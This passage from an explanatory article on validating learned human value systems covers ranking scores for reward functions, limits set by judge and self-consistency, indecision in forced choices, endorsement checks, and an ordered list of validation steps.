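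The options can include gambles. In their driving example, a safe trip has a reward of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, so a trip with a 10 per cent risk of crashing has an expected reward of 4 and ranks above staying parked. A person who would rather stay parked than take that risk ranks one of the six pairs differently, which gives a score of 0.67. Without the gamble, the score would be 1, and the test would not show that the penalty for crashing is too small. However, every pair counts equally, so this error lowers the score no more than misranking two nearly identical trips would.

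Muslimani and colleagues gave the score to 11 reinforcement learning practitioners who were choosing between reward functions for a simple simulated task. The practitioners were 41 per cent more successful at choosing rewards that led to good policies when they had the score than when they saw only the reward functions, and nine of the 11 preferred having it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) applies the same formula to people's judgements of pairs of trajectories.

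The reliability of human judges limits how closely a model can agree with them, and the two evaluators in the Dutch consultation study gave the same answer less than half the time. A person's own consistency sets a similar limit when a model is tested against their answers. If someone departs from their usual answer 15 per cent of the time, no model can be expected to predict more than 85 per cent of their answers, and two rounds of their own answers would match only about 75 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 80 per cent could therefore be close to the best possible for one person and mediocre for another.

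Inconsistent answers can come from indecision rather than carelessness. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model people who hold several priorities that no common scale reconciles. Someone who has to choose between saving a parent and saving 1,000 strangers may have no settled answer, so a forced choice can be arbitrary. In the paper's simulations, treating such answers as decisive caused large errors on some measures and modest ones on others. Letting people report indecision also reduced the number of questions needed. A retest should therefore offer "I can't decide" as an answer, and a model that confidently predicts a choice when the person is undecided is wrong even if it matches the forced answer.

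Flanigan and Si describe another gap that no number of held-out comparisons would reveal. Some priorities concern a whole set of decisions. For example, a city planner may not want one neighbourhood to receive most of the traffic, but can't express this by choosing between two routes for one trip. A program could predict all the planner's choices and still produce a traffic pattern the planner rejects. The planner would have to see the combined results to notice the problem.

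This is one reason to ask people whether they endorse the learned value system. A program can show them its weights, the choices they imply and the overall outcome, and invite corrections. But people may accept a flattering description or stay close to the first numbers they see, a problem that also affected the sliders in the Moral Machine. A stricter test would show each person their own estimated value system next to someone else's, without labels, and check how often people recognise their own.

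The most demanding check is to predict choices in a changed setting before anyone makes them. The best choices to test are those on which the competing estimates disagree. To compare 0.60 with 0.68, a researcher could use the pair of routes with a cutoff of 0.667 and add a pair with a cutoff of 0.64. An estimate of 0.60 predicts the frugal route in both pairs, and 0.68 predicts the faster one in both. The driver with a true weight of 0.65 would take the faster route at the 0.64 cutoff and the frugal one at 0.667, so each estimate would fail once. A wrong prediction could also mean that the driver's priorities changed along with the setting, so the researcher should repeat some of the old questions.

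### An order for the checks

The order matters because a failure at one stage makes the later results hard to interpret.

1. Run the algorithm on simulated agents with known weights, including some who break its assumptions.
2. Before fitting real data, set aside some choices, some people and at least one setting that differs from the rest.
3. Test the grounding one value at a time, using new judgements on options where plausible meanings of the value disagree. Correct any value that fails before interpreting the weights.
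4. Fit the weights from many starting points and report the whole range that fits the data.
5. Predict the held-out choices, with separate scores for random and near-optimal pairs. Compare the scores with those of equal weights and with how consistently people repeat their own answers.
6. Train a policy and examine what it does. If there is a trusted stand-in for the true reward, measure the distance to it on transitions that include the policy's own.
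7. Predict choices in the setting kept aside, then show people the results and let them object. If they reject a value system that passed every earlier check, look for a value missing from the list or a priority that single choices can't express.
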